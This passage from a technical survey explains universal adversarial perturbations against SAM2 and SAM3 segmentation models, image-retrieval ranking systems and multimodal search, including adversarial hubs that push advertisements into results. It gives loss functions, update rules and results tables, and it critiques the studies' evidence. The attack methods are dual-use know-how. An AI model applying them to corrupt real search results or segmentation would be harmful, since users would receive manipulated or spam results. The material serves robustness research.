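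Memory can't be the only reason SAM2 resists DarkSAM, though. According to Ravi and colleagues, the memory is empty when SAM2 processes a single image, and the model then behaves like SAM. Yet DarkSAM doesn't destroy SAM2's masks on single frames, as it should if memory were the main protection. When DarkSAM was optimised on the smallest SAM2 model and tested with point prompts, mean IoU averaged 58.8% on video and 60.6% on single frames. SAM2 also differs from SAM in its image encoder and training data, which may account for much of its resistance. *Vanish into Thin Air* mentions the architecture and the data as likely causes.

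The replacement attack, UAP-SAM2, divides each frame into 256 regions and places one random prompt in each, so the noise doesn't depend on any particular prompt. It then sums three loss terms.

- Semantic confusion works on the masks. It pushes the object's pixels towards the background and, unlike DarkSAM, keeps the real background as background.
- Feature shift works on the image encoder. It moves the features of the perturbed frame away from the average features of several randomly altered copies of the clean frame, and towards those of frames from other videos.
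- Memory misalignment lowers the similarity between the encoder's features for consecutive perturbed frames, cos( E(xᵢ₊₁ + δ), E(xᵢ + δ) ), so that what the memory holds no longer fits the current frame.

That last term is hard for a universal perturbation to satisfy, since adding the same δ to two nearly identical frames would ordinarily leave them alike. The paper nevertheless reports that the similarity to neighbouring frames and to the first frame declines over the course of a perturbed video.

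Without an attack, SAM2 scored above 76% on average across the video and image tests. The table shows mean IoU under attack, averaged over three datasets. Every test used point prompts.

| Model | Video, noise computed with points | Single frames, noise computed with points | Video, noise computed with boxes | Single frames, noise computed with boxes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SAM2-T | 37.7% | 42.0% | 47.8% | 52.7% |
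| SAM2-S | 38.1% | 42.6% | 33.7% | 34.9% |
| SAM2.1-T | 49.0% | 39.2% | 46.4% | 46.7% |

UAP-SAM2 removes roughly half of SAM2's performance, while DarkSAM removes a fifth at the same perturbation budget. This is a clear improvement, but the scores are still far above the near-zero scores on SAM. The paper also claims that UAP-SAM2 is consistently stronger on video than on single images, and attributes this to its attack on SAM2's memory. The results on SAM2.1-T contradict this claim, since noise crafted with point prompts gives a score ten points lower on single frames than on video.

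### Universal Concept Disruption and the presence score

With a text prompt, SAM3 can fail in a way that the earlier models couldn't: it can decide that the concept isn't in the picture. Carion and colleagues separated this decision from the search for the object's location. The model proposes many candidate masks, and candidate i gets a raw score ℓᵢ for how well it matches the phrase. A separate component produces one raw score p for whether the concept appears anywhere in the image. The final score is

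sᵢ = σ(ℓᵢ) · σ(p)

where σ squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1. In the tests below, candidates with sᵢ under 0.5 are dropped. If the presence score σ(p) falls to 0.4, no candidate can score above 0.4, and the model returns nothing however good its masks are. This happens without any attacker. *SAM 3 Sees More Than It Detects* (2026) found that a low presence score can block every detection even when another part of the model still responds to the concept.

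Wang, Zhang and Yang (2026), in *Universal Concept Disruption for SAM3 Image Segmentation*, a preprint of August 2026, built an attack around this product. Universal Concept Disruption (UCD) is white-box and minimises

J = 0.5 · L_score + 0.15 · L_area + 0.5 · L_dice − D_feat

averaged over training images and over phrases that really apply to them.

- L_score is the average amount by which the ten highest final scores sᵢ exceed a set margin.
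- L_area is the share of the image covered by the top three masks, so lowering it shrinks whatever survives.
- L_dice compares each of the top three masks under attack with the top three clean masks and takes the largest overlap. The overlap measure is Dice, twice the shared area divided by the sum of the two areas.
- D_feat is the squared change in the image features divided by their original squared size. The minus sign means that the attack makes this change as large as it can.

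Wang and colleagues trained on only 100 images, 50 from each of two datasets, with up to four phrases per image. They made two updates per image, or 200 in total, with a perturbation budget of 8/255. They tested on 100 images from each of five datasets and repeated the sampling three times.

Wang and colleagues' main measure is mask average precision (mask AP). SAM3 returns a list of scored masks, and a mask counts as correct if its IoU with a true object passes a threshold. Precision is the share of returned masks that are correct. AP averages precision going down the list from the highest score, so it falls when the model misses objects or returns incorrect masks. The COCO version used here also averages over ten IoU thresholds from 50% to 95%. The second measure, cgF1, is SAM3's own score, and it also covers phrases for things that aren't in the image. Wang and colleagues turned the older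 attacks into universal ones and gave them all the same perturbation budget, data and number of updates.

| Attack on SAM3 | Mask AP, average of five datasets | cgF1, average of two datasets |
|---|---|---|
| None | 59.43 | 50.32 |
| DarkSAM | 59.52 | 50.24 |
| UAP-SAM2 | 56.82 | 46.20 |
| CPA | 47.54 | 28.44 |
| GRAT | 21.76 | 22.24 |
| UCD | 18.73 | 20.49 |

DarkSAM has no effect, and UAP-SAM2 has hardly any. UCD removes more than two thirds of the model's mask AP, and its noise also transfers to the updated SAM3.1. Surprisingly, GRAT, a 2024 attack on SAM and models derived from it, achieves 93% of UCD's reduction in AP, even though it predates the presence score. The three-point gap between the two attacks is small for samples of 100 images per dataset, and the comparison includes no measure of spread.

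### Is the presence score really the weak point?

Wang and colleagues call the presence score a critical new attack surface, but their ablation, which varies the score loss's target, doesn't support giving the presence score that much prominence.

| Target of the score loss | Mask AP |
|---|---|
| Presence score only | 57.34 |
| Candidate scores only | 37.45 |
| Product of both | 18.73 |

Attacking the presence score alone lowers AP by about 2 points. A score below 0.5 would delete every mask, so a successful attack would have brought AP close to zero. The noise evidently couldn't push the score that low on most images, at least with 200 updates and a budget of 8/255.

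Attacking presence does matter when it is combined with the other target. Attacking the two separately lowers SAM3's AP by about 2 and 22 points, while attacking them together lowers it by 41. This is plausibly because the final score is the product of two factors. If both factors start at 0.95, the final score is 0.90. To push it below 0.5, the attacker has to lower one factor alone to about 0.52, or both to 0.70.

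The rest of the evidence suggests that the attack works mainly through the image features. Removing D_feat weakened UCD more than removing any other loss term. Shuffling the phrases between images, so that many no longer matched, still produced an attack that cut AP to 27.71. The presence score for a mismatched phrase should already be low, so the score loss can't reduce it much further, and something else must be causing most of the drop in AP.

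*Universal Cross-Prompt Adversarial Attacks on Promptable Concept Segmentation* (Zhou, Hu and colleagues, September 2026) introduced AdvPCS, a second attack on SAM3. In the paper's tests, three older attacks with no presence term lowered both the quality of SAM3's masks and its presence score, which is the model's confidence that the object exists. Spoiling the features seems to lower the presence score as a side effect. AdvPCS still targets the score directly. It pulls both the presence score and the candidate scores towards 1% for points, boxes and phrases together, and always trains on the prompts that are currently hardest to defeat.

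### Robustness or mismatch?

AdvPCS also tests three of the older attacks that were claimed to fail on SAM3, and it reports sharply different results.

| Attack adapted to SAM3 | UCD tests: mask AP (clean 59.4) | AdvPCS tests: mean IoU on images (clean 81.7%) |
|---|---|---|
| DarkSAM | 59.5 | 74.3% |
| S-RA | 58.5 | 23.0% |
| UAP-SAM2 | 56.8 | 11.6% |
| The paper's own attack | 18.7 | 2.5% |

UAP-SAM2 is nearly harmless in the UCD study but nearly disables the model in the study by Zhou, Hu and colleagues. The studies use different measures and datasets, but these differences can't explain a gap this wide. The type of prompt can't explain it either, because UAP-SAM2 cut SAM3's mean IoU from 68.5% to 1.2% on video with text prompts alone. The most likely cause is the amount of training. For images, Zhou, Hu and colleagues optimised each attack on 1,500 frames for 15 passes, one frame at a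 time, which makes 22,500 updates, over a hundred times as many as in the UCD study.

The larger budget, 10/255 instead of 8/255, probably helped as well. Under UCD, AP falls steeply as the budget grows, from 56.7 at 4/255 to 18.7 at 8/255 and 5.8 at 16/255. UCD's weak result at 4/255 may be partly due to short training, because AdvPCS did substantial damage at that budget.

UAP-SAM2's failure in the UCD study is therefore weak evidence that SAM3 is robust. Giving every attack 200 updates makes the attacks easier to compare, but it favours those that work quickly, and a defender has no reason to assume that an attacker will stop at 200.

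DarkSAM, by contrast, stays weak on SAM3 even with the longer training. It was also weak in tests run by a team that includes several of its inventors, who had every reason to adapt it properly, so the mismatch looks real. DarkSAM's main loss acts on the output masks, as does that of Attack-SAM, another early method, which left SAM3 at 70.2% in the same tests. UAD, which disturbs only the image encoder's features, brought SAM3 down to 27.2%. S-RA is an exception, because it tries to stop SAM from segmenting particular regions and still did well. But the overall pattern fits what the UCD ablation found about features, and it suggests that attacks on the shared image features transfer better to a new architecture than attacks tied to one model's output.

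On this evidence, SAM3 seemed robust on single images mostly because the attacks were poorly matched to it or undertrained. The case is less clear for SAM2, because even UAP-SAM2, the attack designed for it, left it with about half of its clean score. Short training doesn't explain that result, since UAP-SAM2 ran for ten passes over its training frames and its effect levelled off after that.

SAM3 resists AdvPCS better on video than on images, with an average mean IoU of 18.3% under attack compared with 2.5%. Box prompts account for most of the remaining accuracy. On YouTube-VOS videos, the score fell from 85.3% to 6.3% with points, but only from 88.3% to 39.6% with boxes. SAM3's tracker inherits SAM2's memory, which may help it recover, but the same memory can also carry damage over to clean frames. When Wang and colleagues added their noise to the first 14 frames of 15-frame clips and left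 the last frame clean, mask AP on that last frame still dropped from 53.9 to 43.6.

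## How can one pattern added to a query corrupt a search ranking?

The attacks that damaged SAM3 most did much of that damage by disturbing the features from its image encoder. An image retrieval system uses only such features to rank a stored collection of pictures, the gallery, by how closely each one resembles a user's photograph, the query. Someone who photographs a church tower, for example, wants other pictures of the same church. The attacker adds one fixed noise pattern to every query, leaving the gallery unchanged, to fill the top of the ranking with unrelated pictures.

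*Universal Perturbation Attack Against Image Retrieval* (Li et al., 2019) presented its attack as the first attempt at a universal attack on image retrieval. The method in *Unsupervised Adversarial Attacks on Deep Feature-based Retrieval with GAN* (2019) also changes the query, but trains a network to make a new perturbation for each query.

### From photograph to ranked list

The systems that Li and colleagues attacked use a convolutional network to turn a photograph into a stack of feature maps. Each map is a grid of numbers that records where in the picture one kind of visual detail appears. The system then condenses each map into a single number, a step known as pooling. *Fine-tuning CNN Image Retrieval with No Human Annotation* (2017) describes the two kinds of pooling that matter here. MAC, short for maximum activations of convolutions, keeps the largest value in the map. GeM, or generalised-mean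 pooling, computes

f = ( (1/n) · (x₁ᵖ + x₂ᵖ + … + xₙᵖ) )^(1/p)

where x₁ to xₙ are the values in the map. At p = 1 this is the ordinary average, and as p grows it approaches the maximum. For a map with the values 0, 0, 0 and 4, the average is 1, the maximum is 4, and GeM with p = 3 gives about 2.5.

The pooled numbers form a vector with one entry per feature map, typically 256, 512 or 2,048 entries depending on the network. The system scales this vector to length 1, and the result is the image's embedding. To answer a query, it measures the Euclidean distance from the query's embedding to every embedding in the gallery and sorts the gallery from nearest to farthest. For two vectors a and b of length 1,

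‖a − b‖² = 2 − 2 (a · b)

so the nearest image is also the one with the largest inner product. During training, the network learns to bring the embeddings of matching pictures together and to keep those of other pictures apart.

An attacker who knows the network can compute how each pixel of the query affects each of these distances. This method doesn't work for the last step, the sort, because sorting has no useful gradient.

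### Scoring a ranking

A ranking can be partly right, so it needs a graded score. For each relevant picture in the list, average precision takes the share of pictures up to and including that one that are relevant, then averages these shares. Mean average precision (mAP) is the mean of this score over all queries. The mask AP used for SAM3 applies the same idea to a ranked list of masks.

Suppose the gallery holds three relevant pictures, and the system ranks them first, second and fifth. The precision at those ranks is 1/1, 2/2 and 3/5, so the average precision is 0.87. If an attack pushes the pictures down to ranks 4, 10 and 20, the precision values become 1/4, 2/10 and 3/20, and the average precision falls to 0.20.

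Precision at 10, a simpler measure, is the share of relevant pictures among the first ten results, again averaged over queries. In the example it falls only from 0.3 to 0.2, because two of the three relevant pictures are still in the top ten, although lower down. Radenović, Iscen and colleagues (2018) use both measures in *Revisiting Oxford and Paris*. They take mAP to reflect the overall quality of the list, and precision at a fixed position to reflect what a user would see when looking through the results.

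### Why a classifier attack fits badly

An attacker can't simply push a query out of its class, because the system's training data may record only which pairs of pictures match.

To corrupt a ranking, the noise has to increase some pictures' distances from the query relative to others, and do so for enough pictures to spoil the list. Moving the query's embedding a long way isn't enough by itself. Suppose three gallery pictures lie at distances of 0.4, 0.6 and 1.2 from the query. If the noise changes these distances to 0.9, 1.0 and 1.3, the query has moved away from all three pictures, but their order is the same.

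The attacker also has to resize the same pattern to fit each query. Classifiers usually crop or pad their inputs to a fixed size, but a retrieval network can accept photographs of many sizes because pooling reduces each feature map, whatever its size, to one number.

Li and colleagues tried three losses, each taking more account of the ranking than the last. All three rely on K-means, a standard method that groups vectors around a chosen number of central points. The researchers applied it to the embeddings of 6,403 photographs. Below, f′ is the embedding of the query with the noise added, and d is Euclidean distance.

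### Clusters in place of classes

The label-wise loss makes the problem look like classification. It treats each cluster as a class, so the number of a picture's cluster serves as its label. Li and colleagues trained a classifier on the retrieval features to predict these labels, then attacked it. If t is the cluster of the clean image and Zᵢ is the score that the classifier gives cluster i for the perturbed image, the loss is

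L = max( 0, Zₜ − (largest Zᵢ among the other clusters) )

The labels need no human annotation. Li and colleagues argue that these labels may help the attack more than true labels would, because they come from the target model's own features.

If the original cluster scores 5 and the next highest scores 3, the loss is 2. The loss reaches zero once any other cluster's score equals the original's, and that image then stops contributing to the gradient. This would count as success against a classifier, but in retrieval the query may have only just crossed into a neighbouring cluster, where it can still lie close to the images it should match.

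### Exchanging near and far

The pair-wise loss works on distances directly. It reverses the triplet loss, a common way to train retrieval models. Ordinary triplet training takes a picture, a match and a non-match, and makes the match closer than the non-match by some margin m. The attack exchanges the two:

L = Σ max( 0, m + d(f_far, f′) − d(f_near, f′) )

Here f_near belongs to a picture from the query's own cluster, and f_far belongs to a picture from the farthest cluster. Both pictures are clean because the attacker changes only the query.

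With a margin of 0.1, a near picture at distance 0.4 and a far picture at 1.2, the loss is 0.9. It drops to zero once the far picture is closer than the near one by at least 0.1, for example when the far picture is at 0.8 and the near one at 0.9. Moving the query into a neighbouring cluster isn't enough, because it has to end up nearer to pictures that were among the least similar in the collection. But the loss ignores all the pictures between these two extremes.

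### Reversing the whole list

The list-wise loss aims to turn the entire ranking upside down. To measure progress, it uses normalised discounted cumulative gain (NDCG), a ranking score that allows several grades of relevance. If the picture at position i has the rating yᵢ, then

DCG = Σᵢ (2^yᵢ − 1) / log₂(i + 1)

The numerator grows steeply with a picture's rating, and the denominator reduces the contribution of pictures further down the ranking. NDCG divides this sum by the largest value any ordering of the same pictures could reach, so a perfect order scores 1.

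Take four pictures rated 3, 2, 1 and 0. Their numerators are 7, 3, 1 and 0.

| Position | Divisor | Contribution in the best order | Contribution in the reversed order |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.00 | 7.00 | 0.00 |
| 2 | 1.58 | 1.89 | 0.63 |
| 3 | 2.00 | 0.50 | 1.50 |
| 4 | 2.32 | 0.00 | 3.01 |
| Sum (DCG) | | 9.39 | 5.15 |

Reversing the list therefore lowers NDCG from 1 to 5.15/9.39, or about 0.55. Even in this worst possible order, the score stays above 0.5 because the best picture drops only three places. In a long list, that picture could drop much further.

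Like the fooling ratio, NDCG has no useful gradient. Suppose the four pictures lie at distances of 0.40, 0.55, 0.80 and 1.10. Moving the second to 0.60 leaves the order and the score unchanged, so the gradient is zero. Moving it to 0.81 swaps it with the third, and the score jumps. *Learning to Rank with Nonsmooth Cost Functions*, by Burges, Ragno and Le, describes this problem for ranking measures in general. These measures depend on the model's scores only through the sorted order, so their derivatives are either zero or undefined.

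LambdaRank, by Burges and colleagues, avoids differentiating the ranking measure. It sorts the list first, then assigns a force to each pair of items. If item k belongs above item j, the method pushes k up and j down with equal force, so the two forces sum to zero. The force is larger if swapping the two items would change NDCG more. Backpropagation then uses these forces as gradients to update the model, which works because each item's score is differentiable even though the sorted order isn't.

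LambdaRank was built to improve search engines. Li and colleagues turn it into an attack by treating the reversed ranking as the ideal one, so the picture that was farthest from the clean query gets the highest rating. For every pair in which the attacker wants k above j, the contribution to the gradient is

w · ( ∇d(f′, fₖ) − ∇d(f′, fⱼ) ), with w = |ΔNDCG| / (1 + e^(d(f′, fⱼ) − d(f′, fₖ)))

where ∇ is the gradient with respect to the noise and ΔNDCG is the change in score from exchanging the two pictures. Stepping against the sum of these terms brings k closer to the query and drives j away.

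The published equation subtracts the gradient of d(f, fⱼ) from itself, which would make every term zero and leave the noise unchanged. The second fⱼ is evidently a misprint for fₖ, since both indices appear in the inequality just before the equation and in the corresponding LambdaRank formula in Burges (2010), *From RankNet to LambdaRank to LambdaMART*. The version above corrects the index and reverses the order of subtraction to absorb the minus sign in the paper's weight.

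Suppose the four pictures are A, B, C and D, from nearest to farthest. The attack treats the reversed list as ideal, so A is rated 0 and D is rated 3. The original order scores 0.55 against this ideal, and the attacker wants to raise that to 1. Exchanging A and D changes NDCG by 0.42, while exchanging C and D changes it by only 0.03. The attack therefore gives the most weight to moving the least similar picture to the top and the most similar one to the bottom.

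The other factor in w depends on the distances and decreases once the pair is in the order the attacker wants. Distances between vectors of length 1 range from 0 to 2, so this factor stays between 0.12 and 0.88, and w depends mostly on the change in NDCG.

The evidence that these pair exchanges can stand in for a gradient comes from experiments. Burges and colleagues tried ten rules for the force between items and kept the one that gave the best results on web-search data. Burges later described a test of whether a trained ranker had reached a peak in NDCG. The test moves the model's weights slightly in many random directions and checks that NDCG falls each time. If it falls in all of 459 directions, one can be 99% confident that at most 1% of directions would have raised it. These checks concern the training of search engines, so they support the attack only indirectly.

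A full ranking is also too long to process, because a gallery of 5,000 pictures contains about 12.5 million pairs for every query. Li and colleagues therefore sample pictures from each cluster and use the reversed order of the cluster centres as the target.

### Updating the noise

All three losses use the same update, which adds momentum to the clipped gradient-sign step. Momentum means that each step also depends on earlier gradients:

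g ← μ · g + ∇L / ‖∇L‖₁

δ ← clip(δ − α · sign(g), −ε, ε)

μ sets how much of the earlier gradients to keep. Dividing by ‖∇L‖₁, the sum of the absolute values of the gradient's entries, gives every image the same influence regardless of gradient size. Otherwise, a single unusual photograph could outweigh many others, because the algorithm updates the noise after each image. The paper has a plus sign before the step, but the label-wise and pair-wise losses must decrease, so the step must go against their gradients.

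Li and colleagues also borrow GD-UAP's device of halving the whole pattern when too much of it has reached the budget.

### Testing it on landmarks

The experiments use six feature extractors, made by combining each of three networks (AlexNet, VGG-16 and ResNet101) with MAC or GeM pooling. Li and colleagues computed a separate pattern for each extractor, using 1,691 query photographs from a collection of Flickr landmark pictures. The results below are white-box, but they also tested the patterns on other networks, on substitute models trained to copy another model's rankings, and on Google's image search.

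The test sets are Oxford5k and Paris6k, which contain roughly 5,000 and 6,400 photographs. Each has 55 queries, five for each of 11 landmarks. Radenović and colleagues found errors in the original labels and created revised versions of both sets, with 70 queries each and three levels of difficulty. At the Easy level, only clear views of the landmark count as relevant. At the Hard level, only views that are difficult to match count, for example because of poor light or an unusual angle. At the Medium level, both kinds count.

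To succeed, an attack has to work on test landmarks that the attacker's images didn't show. According to *Fine-tuning CNN Image Retrieval with No Human Annotation*, the Flickr training collection left out every group of pictures that contained a photograph from the test sets, Oxford5k and Paris6k.

To summarise the damage, Li and colleagues introduced the dropping rate, the percentage of the clean score that the attack removes:

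DR = (clean score − score under attack) / clean score · 100%

The mean dropping rate is the average dropping rate over 14 scores. Two are the mAP on the original Oxford5k and Paris6k. The other 12 are the mAP and the precision at 10 on the revised version of each dataset, at each level of difficulty.

The table shows mAP on Oxford5k.

| Feature extractor | Clean | Label-wise | Pair-wise | List-wise |
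|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlexNet, MAC | 57.11 | 46.99 | 29.61 | 27.88 |
| AlexNet, GeM | 59.86 | 35.49 | 29.31 | 26.48 |
| VGG-16, MAC | 81.45 | 42.70 | 37.60 | 35.57 |
| VGG-16, GeM | 85.24 | 46.08 | 43.71 | 41.94 |
| ResNet101, MAC | 81.69 | 58.52 | 35.31 | 34.08 |
| ResNet101, GeM | 86.24 | 68.45 | 34.81 | 31.73 |

The score of the most accurate extractor, ResNet101 with GeM, falls from 86.24 to 68.45 under the label-wise loss, to 34.81 under the pair-wise loss, and to 31.73 (a 63% drop) under the list-wise loss.

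On the revised Paris set at medium difficulty, this extractor normally returns an average of 9.8 relevant pictures among the first ten (precision at 10). With the list-wise noise added to the query, it returns 2.9. In the paper's examples, a picture of a building with label-wise noise brings up pictures of dogs, while noise made with the other two losses mostly brings up sculptures and oil paintings. This resembles the way universal noise makes classifiers favor a few dominant labels.

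An mAP of 31.73% is still far better than chance. In the label counts that Radenović and colleagues published, a group of Oxford queries has about 45 relevant pictures in a gallery of about 5,000, so a random order would score around 1%. Under attack, the search engine performs poorly but still recognises many of the landmarks.

### How much does the choice of loss matter?

The mean dropping rates cover both cities and all levels of difficulty.

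| Feature extractor | Label-wise | Pair-wise | List-wise |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlexNet, MAC | 15.47% | 44.35% | 48.33% |
| AlexNet, GeM | 43.51% | 54.12% | 56.88% |
| VGG-16, MAC | 61.80% | 66.94% | 67.96% |
| VGG-16, GeM | 57.60% | 62.64% | 63.72% |
| ResNet101, MAC | 31.27% | 59.71% | 62.60% |
| ResNet101, GeM | 23.76% | 66.69% | 68.47% |

List-wise attacks remove between 48.33% and 68.47% of the score, and only AlexNet with MAC loses less than 50%. The loss depends heavily on the structure of the noise. For two of the extractors, Li and colleagues also computed a pattern on a network with the same design but random parameters, and it removed less than 6% of the score.

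Most of the improvement comes from attacking distances instead of cluster labels. Switching from the label-wise to the pair-wise loss raises the mean dropping rate by 20 percentage points on average, while switching from the pair-wise to the list-wise loss adds only 2. The pair-wise loss is sometimes more effective than the list-wise loss. On Paris6k, it lowers the mAP of VGG-16 with MAC to 23.76, compared with 25.38 for the list-wise loss, and the result for VGG-16 with GeM is similar. The paper gives one figure for each test and no measure of spread, so differences this small could be due to chance.

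The gain may be small because the attacker doesn't need to reverse the whole ranking. A search fails once unrelated pictures fill the first page, regardless of how the later results are ordered.

The label-wise results also vary too much to show that classifier attacks are generally unsuited to retrieval. The label-wise loss does about 90% as much damage as the list-wise loss on VGG-16, but only about a third as much on ResNet101 with GeM. The weaker results may be partly due to this particular loss, which stops pushing the embedding at the first cluster border. The comparison doesn't include a version that keeps pushing past the border, or the simple approach of moving the perturbed embedding as far as possible from the clean one, and either might have done better.

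Mean dropping rates are relative, so a small loss on a difficult test can count as much as a large one on an easy test. On the hard version of the revised Oxford set, AlexNet with MAC falls from 10.43 to 4.06. That loss of about 6 points is a dropping rate of 61%, close to the rate for the 54 points that ResNet101 with GeM loses on Oxford5k. The dropping rate also differs from the fooling ratio for classifiers because it doesn't count failures. A rate of 68% could mean that every search loses about two thirds of its quality, or that two thirds of the searches fail completely and the rest work as before. The difference matters for an attack that is meant to work on most inputs, but it can't be determined from the published averages.

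The largest gap in the evidence is that Li and colleagues require ‖δ‖∞ ≤ ε but give no value for ε, the perturbation budget. Without it, we can't tell whether their noise is as faint as the 10/255 that is common in attacks on classifiers and segmentation models, or compare the damage across these settings. The tests also cover only 22 landmarks in two cities and networks trained to recognise landmarks, so they don't show how well the attack would work on a search engine for clothes or faces.

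### Random resizing

Each time the algorithm uses a training photograph, it resizes the photograph to a random size, roughly keeping its proportions. It then resizes the pattern to match, adds it, clips the pixel values to the range from 0 to 255 and computes the loss. The pattern therefore has to work at many sizes. The table shows the mean dropping rate of the list-wise attack for different ranges of image size, in pixels.

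| Image sizes used to compute the noise | AlexNet, GeM | VGG-16, GeM |
|---|---|---|
| 362 only | 16.89% | 25.87% |
| 1024 only | 24.69% | 30.42% |
| 768 to 1024 | 39.21% | 42.08% |
| 512 to 1024 | 51.41% | 55.02% |
| 256 to 1024 | 56.88% | 63.72% |
| 128 to 1024 | 53.21% | 61.93% |

The attack is weakest at a size of 362 pixels, even though the retrieval networks were trained at that size. Random sizes between 256 and 1024 pixels raise the rate from 16.89% to 56.88% for AlexNet with GeM, and from 25.87% to 63.72% for VGG-16 with GeM.

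These gains of about 40 percentage points are much larger than the 13 and 6 points gained on the same two extractors by replacing the label-wise loss with the list-wise loss. Li and colleagues say their experiments share the same setting, so the label-wise attack presumably used random resizing too. If so, the label-wise loss with random resizing did considerably more damage than the list-wise loss at a single size.

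This is probably because a convolutional filter responds to details of a certain size in pixels. When the attacker enlarges a pattern from 362 to 1024 pixels, stripes 4 pixels wide become about 11 pixels wide, and a filter that responded strongly to the narrow stripes may hardly react to the wide ones. Computing the noise at 1024 pixels alone doesn't solve this, because queries vary in size. In the revised Oxford and Paris tests, each query is a photograph cropped to a rectangle around the landmark. Retrieval systems may also process the same query at several sizes and combine the embeddings, as *Fine-tuning CNN Image Retrieval with No Human Annotation* recommends. Noise that works at one size would then affect only part of the combined result.

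Widening the range of sizes helps only up to a point. Including sizes down to 128 pixels lowered the rate for both extractors by 2 to 4 points compared with the range from 256 to 1024. At 128 pixels, much of the pattern's fine detail disappears, and making the noise work at that size weakens it at larger sizes.

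## What changes when the attack is on stored images, hash codes or matches between images and text?

Li and colleagues add noise to the query, and their attack succeeds if the search returns wrong images, no matter which ones. A seller who wants a product to appear in other people's searches controls a stored image instead, the product's photograph. The seller's task is harder because that photograph has to match those queries more closely than rival images do.

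Zhou, Niu and colleagues (2020), in *Adversarial Ranking Attack and Defense*, call an attack on stored images a candidate attack. The attacker changes a stored image to raise its rank, or changes a competitor's image to lower its rank. In their query attack, someone intercepts a query and changes it to move particular products up or down the ranking.

### Raising the rank of any stored image

Take one stored image c and a set Q of queries for which it should rank higher. X is the gallery and d is the distance between embeddings. The loss is

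L(c, Q) = Σ_{q in Q} Σ_{x in X} max( 0, d(q, c) − d(q, x) )

This is the triplet loss without its margin. Each term compares c with one rival x and is zero if c is closer to the query than x. Suppose c is 0.8 from the query and three rivals are at 0.4, 0.7 and 0.9. The terms are 0.4, 0.1 and 0, so the loss is 0.5, and c ranks third. If the attack brings c to 0.6, the loss falls to 0.2 and c ranks second.

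In the universal version, the same perturbation δ has to work for a whole set C of stored images, so the attacker minimises

Σ_{c in C} L(c + δ, Q), with ‖δ‖∞ ≤ ε

Zhou and colleagues tested this on MNIST, a collection of small images of handwritten digits. They computed the perturbation on 5% of the test images and tested it on a separate 5%, with one target query or one target image at a time. The table gives average ranks as a percentage of the list, so 0% is the top and a randomly chosen image averages 50%. In the tests that lower a rank, the target starts near the top.

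| Goal | Separate perturbation for each image | Universal, images used to compute it | Universal, unseen images |
|---|---|---|---|
| Raise a stored image by changing it | 50% → 2.1% | 50% → 18.1% | 50% → 18.5% |
| Lower a stored image by changing it | 2.1% → 93.9% | 0.6% → 9.5% | 0.7% → 9.4% |
| Raise a stored image by changing the query | 50% → 0.2% | 50% → 20.5% | 50% → 21.0% |
| Lower a stored image by changing the query | 0.5% → 94.1% | 2.1% → 7.6% | 2.2% → 7.4% |

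The universal perturbation works almost as well on unseen images as on those used to compute it, possibly because images of the same digit look so alike. But it is much weaker than a perturbation made for one image. MNIST has 10,000 test images, so an image with a rank of 18.5% is around place 1,850, where no user would see it. Lowering an image's rank looks less impressive in percentages but would be more useful to an attacker. For example, a competitor's image that drops from 0.7% to 9.4% moves from about place 70 to about place 940.

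The perturbation was probably also easy to see. Its budget appears to have been 0.3 on a scale from 0 to 1, almost eight times the usual 10/255, because the per-image results for changing a stored image match the paper's results for that budget. On photographs of real products, a per-image attack with a budget of 0.01 could raise a stored image to the top of the results for one query. A universal attack might therefore do better on such photographs, but the paper tests it only on digits.

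Raising a stored image's rank is harder when there are more queries. With ten random queries instead of one, even a perturbation made for a single image raised that image's average rank only to 17.9%. Unrelated digits have embeddings in different places, so one stored image can't be close to all of them.

### One stored item for thousands of queries

In text-to-image search, the embedding of one stored item can be close to those of thousands of unrelated queries. *Adversarial Hubness in Multi-Modal Retrieval* (Zhang, Suya and colleagues, 2024) builds on a known side effect of high-dimensional embeddings, in which some points happen to be near an unusually large number of others. A search system returns such a point, called a hub, for many unrelated queries. An adversarial hub is an item, such as an advertisement, that an attacker has deliberately made into a hub.

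Here, "universal" means that one perturbed picture or sound clip has to work across queries. The attacker computes the perturbation for that particular item, and it doesn't have to work when added to another.

The attacked models map text and images into one space, and some of them also map sound, so a user can type a caption and get pictures. The attacker takes 100 sample queries, scales their embeddings to length 1 and averages them to get their centre m. If E is the model's encoder and g is the item to promote, the attacker minimises

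−cos( E(g + δ), m ), with ‖δ‖∞ ≤ ε

Zhang and colleagues ran 1,000 clipped gradient steps, with perturbations limited to 16/255 for images and 0.05 for audio. For each test, they made 100 hubs from randomly chosen items, added them to the gallery one at a time and averaged the results. The ranges below cover four models, or two for audio. The last column gives the share of queries for which a randomly ranked item would reach the top ten.

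| Search | Gallery | Test queries | Hub ranked first | Hub in top ten | Random item in top ten |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Text to image | 5,000 images | 25,000 captions | 62.0–97.6% | 87.5–99.7% | 0.2% |
| Text to audio | 816 clips | the clips' captions | 52.2–58.0% | 81.3–85.8% | 1.2% |
| Image to image | 200 images | 5,724 images | 4.1–20.0% | 66.7–90.7% | 5% |

With ImageBind, one of the models, an adversarial hub ranked first for an average of 21,136 captions, compared with 102 for the strongest natural hub. The share of captions for which the correct image ranked first fell from 48.4% to 10.9%, but the share with the correct image in the top ten fell only from 81.0% to 79.8%, because one hub takes up just one place. A single hub is therefore better suited to spreading spam than to disabling a search engine.

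The result depends on knowing roughly what people search for. The 100 sample captions came from the same collection as the test captions. When the sample captions came from a collection of video clips instead, the hub ranked first for only 35.8% of the test captions.

An item at the centre of the queries can beat the correct answers because it is, on average, more similar to a query than the correct answer is. In ImageBind, the average cosine similarity between two random captions is 0.219. For vectors of length 1, the average similarity between the queries and their centre equals the length of their mean, m, which is the square root of the average similarity over all pairs. That gives √0.219, or about 0.47, and the measured value is 0.454. The hubs don't quite reach the centre, but their average similarity to the captions is 0.392, compared with only 0.311 between an image and its correct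 caption.

This is possible because the captions form a compact group that lies apart from the images, a separation researchers call the modality gap. The average similarity between a random image and the captions is only 0.014. This gap doesn't help the attacker in image-to-image search, where the correct answers lie in the same group as the queries. Zhang and colleagues suggest this is why hubs rarely come first there. The high top-ten rates for that search are less striking than they look, since ten images are a twentieth of the gallery.

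An attacker may prefer a hub that appears only for certain topics. Zhang and colleagues built some hubs of this kind from captions that share a word, such as "cars". These ranked first for 28.6% of the captions with that word and for 0.2% of captions in general. They also divided the 25,000 captions into 1,000 clusters of similar meaning and built hubs for single clusters. These ranked first for every caption in their cluster, but also for 8.6% of unrelated captions, which they call a modest trade-off. However, a cluster holds only 25 captions on average, and 8.6% of the rest is about 2,150, so most of the searches in which such a hub ranks first are unrelated to its topic.

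### Document search without a modality gap

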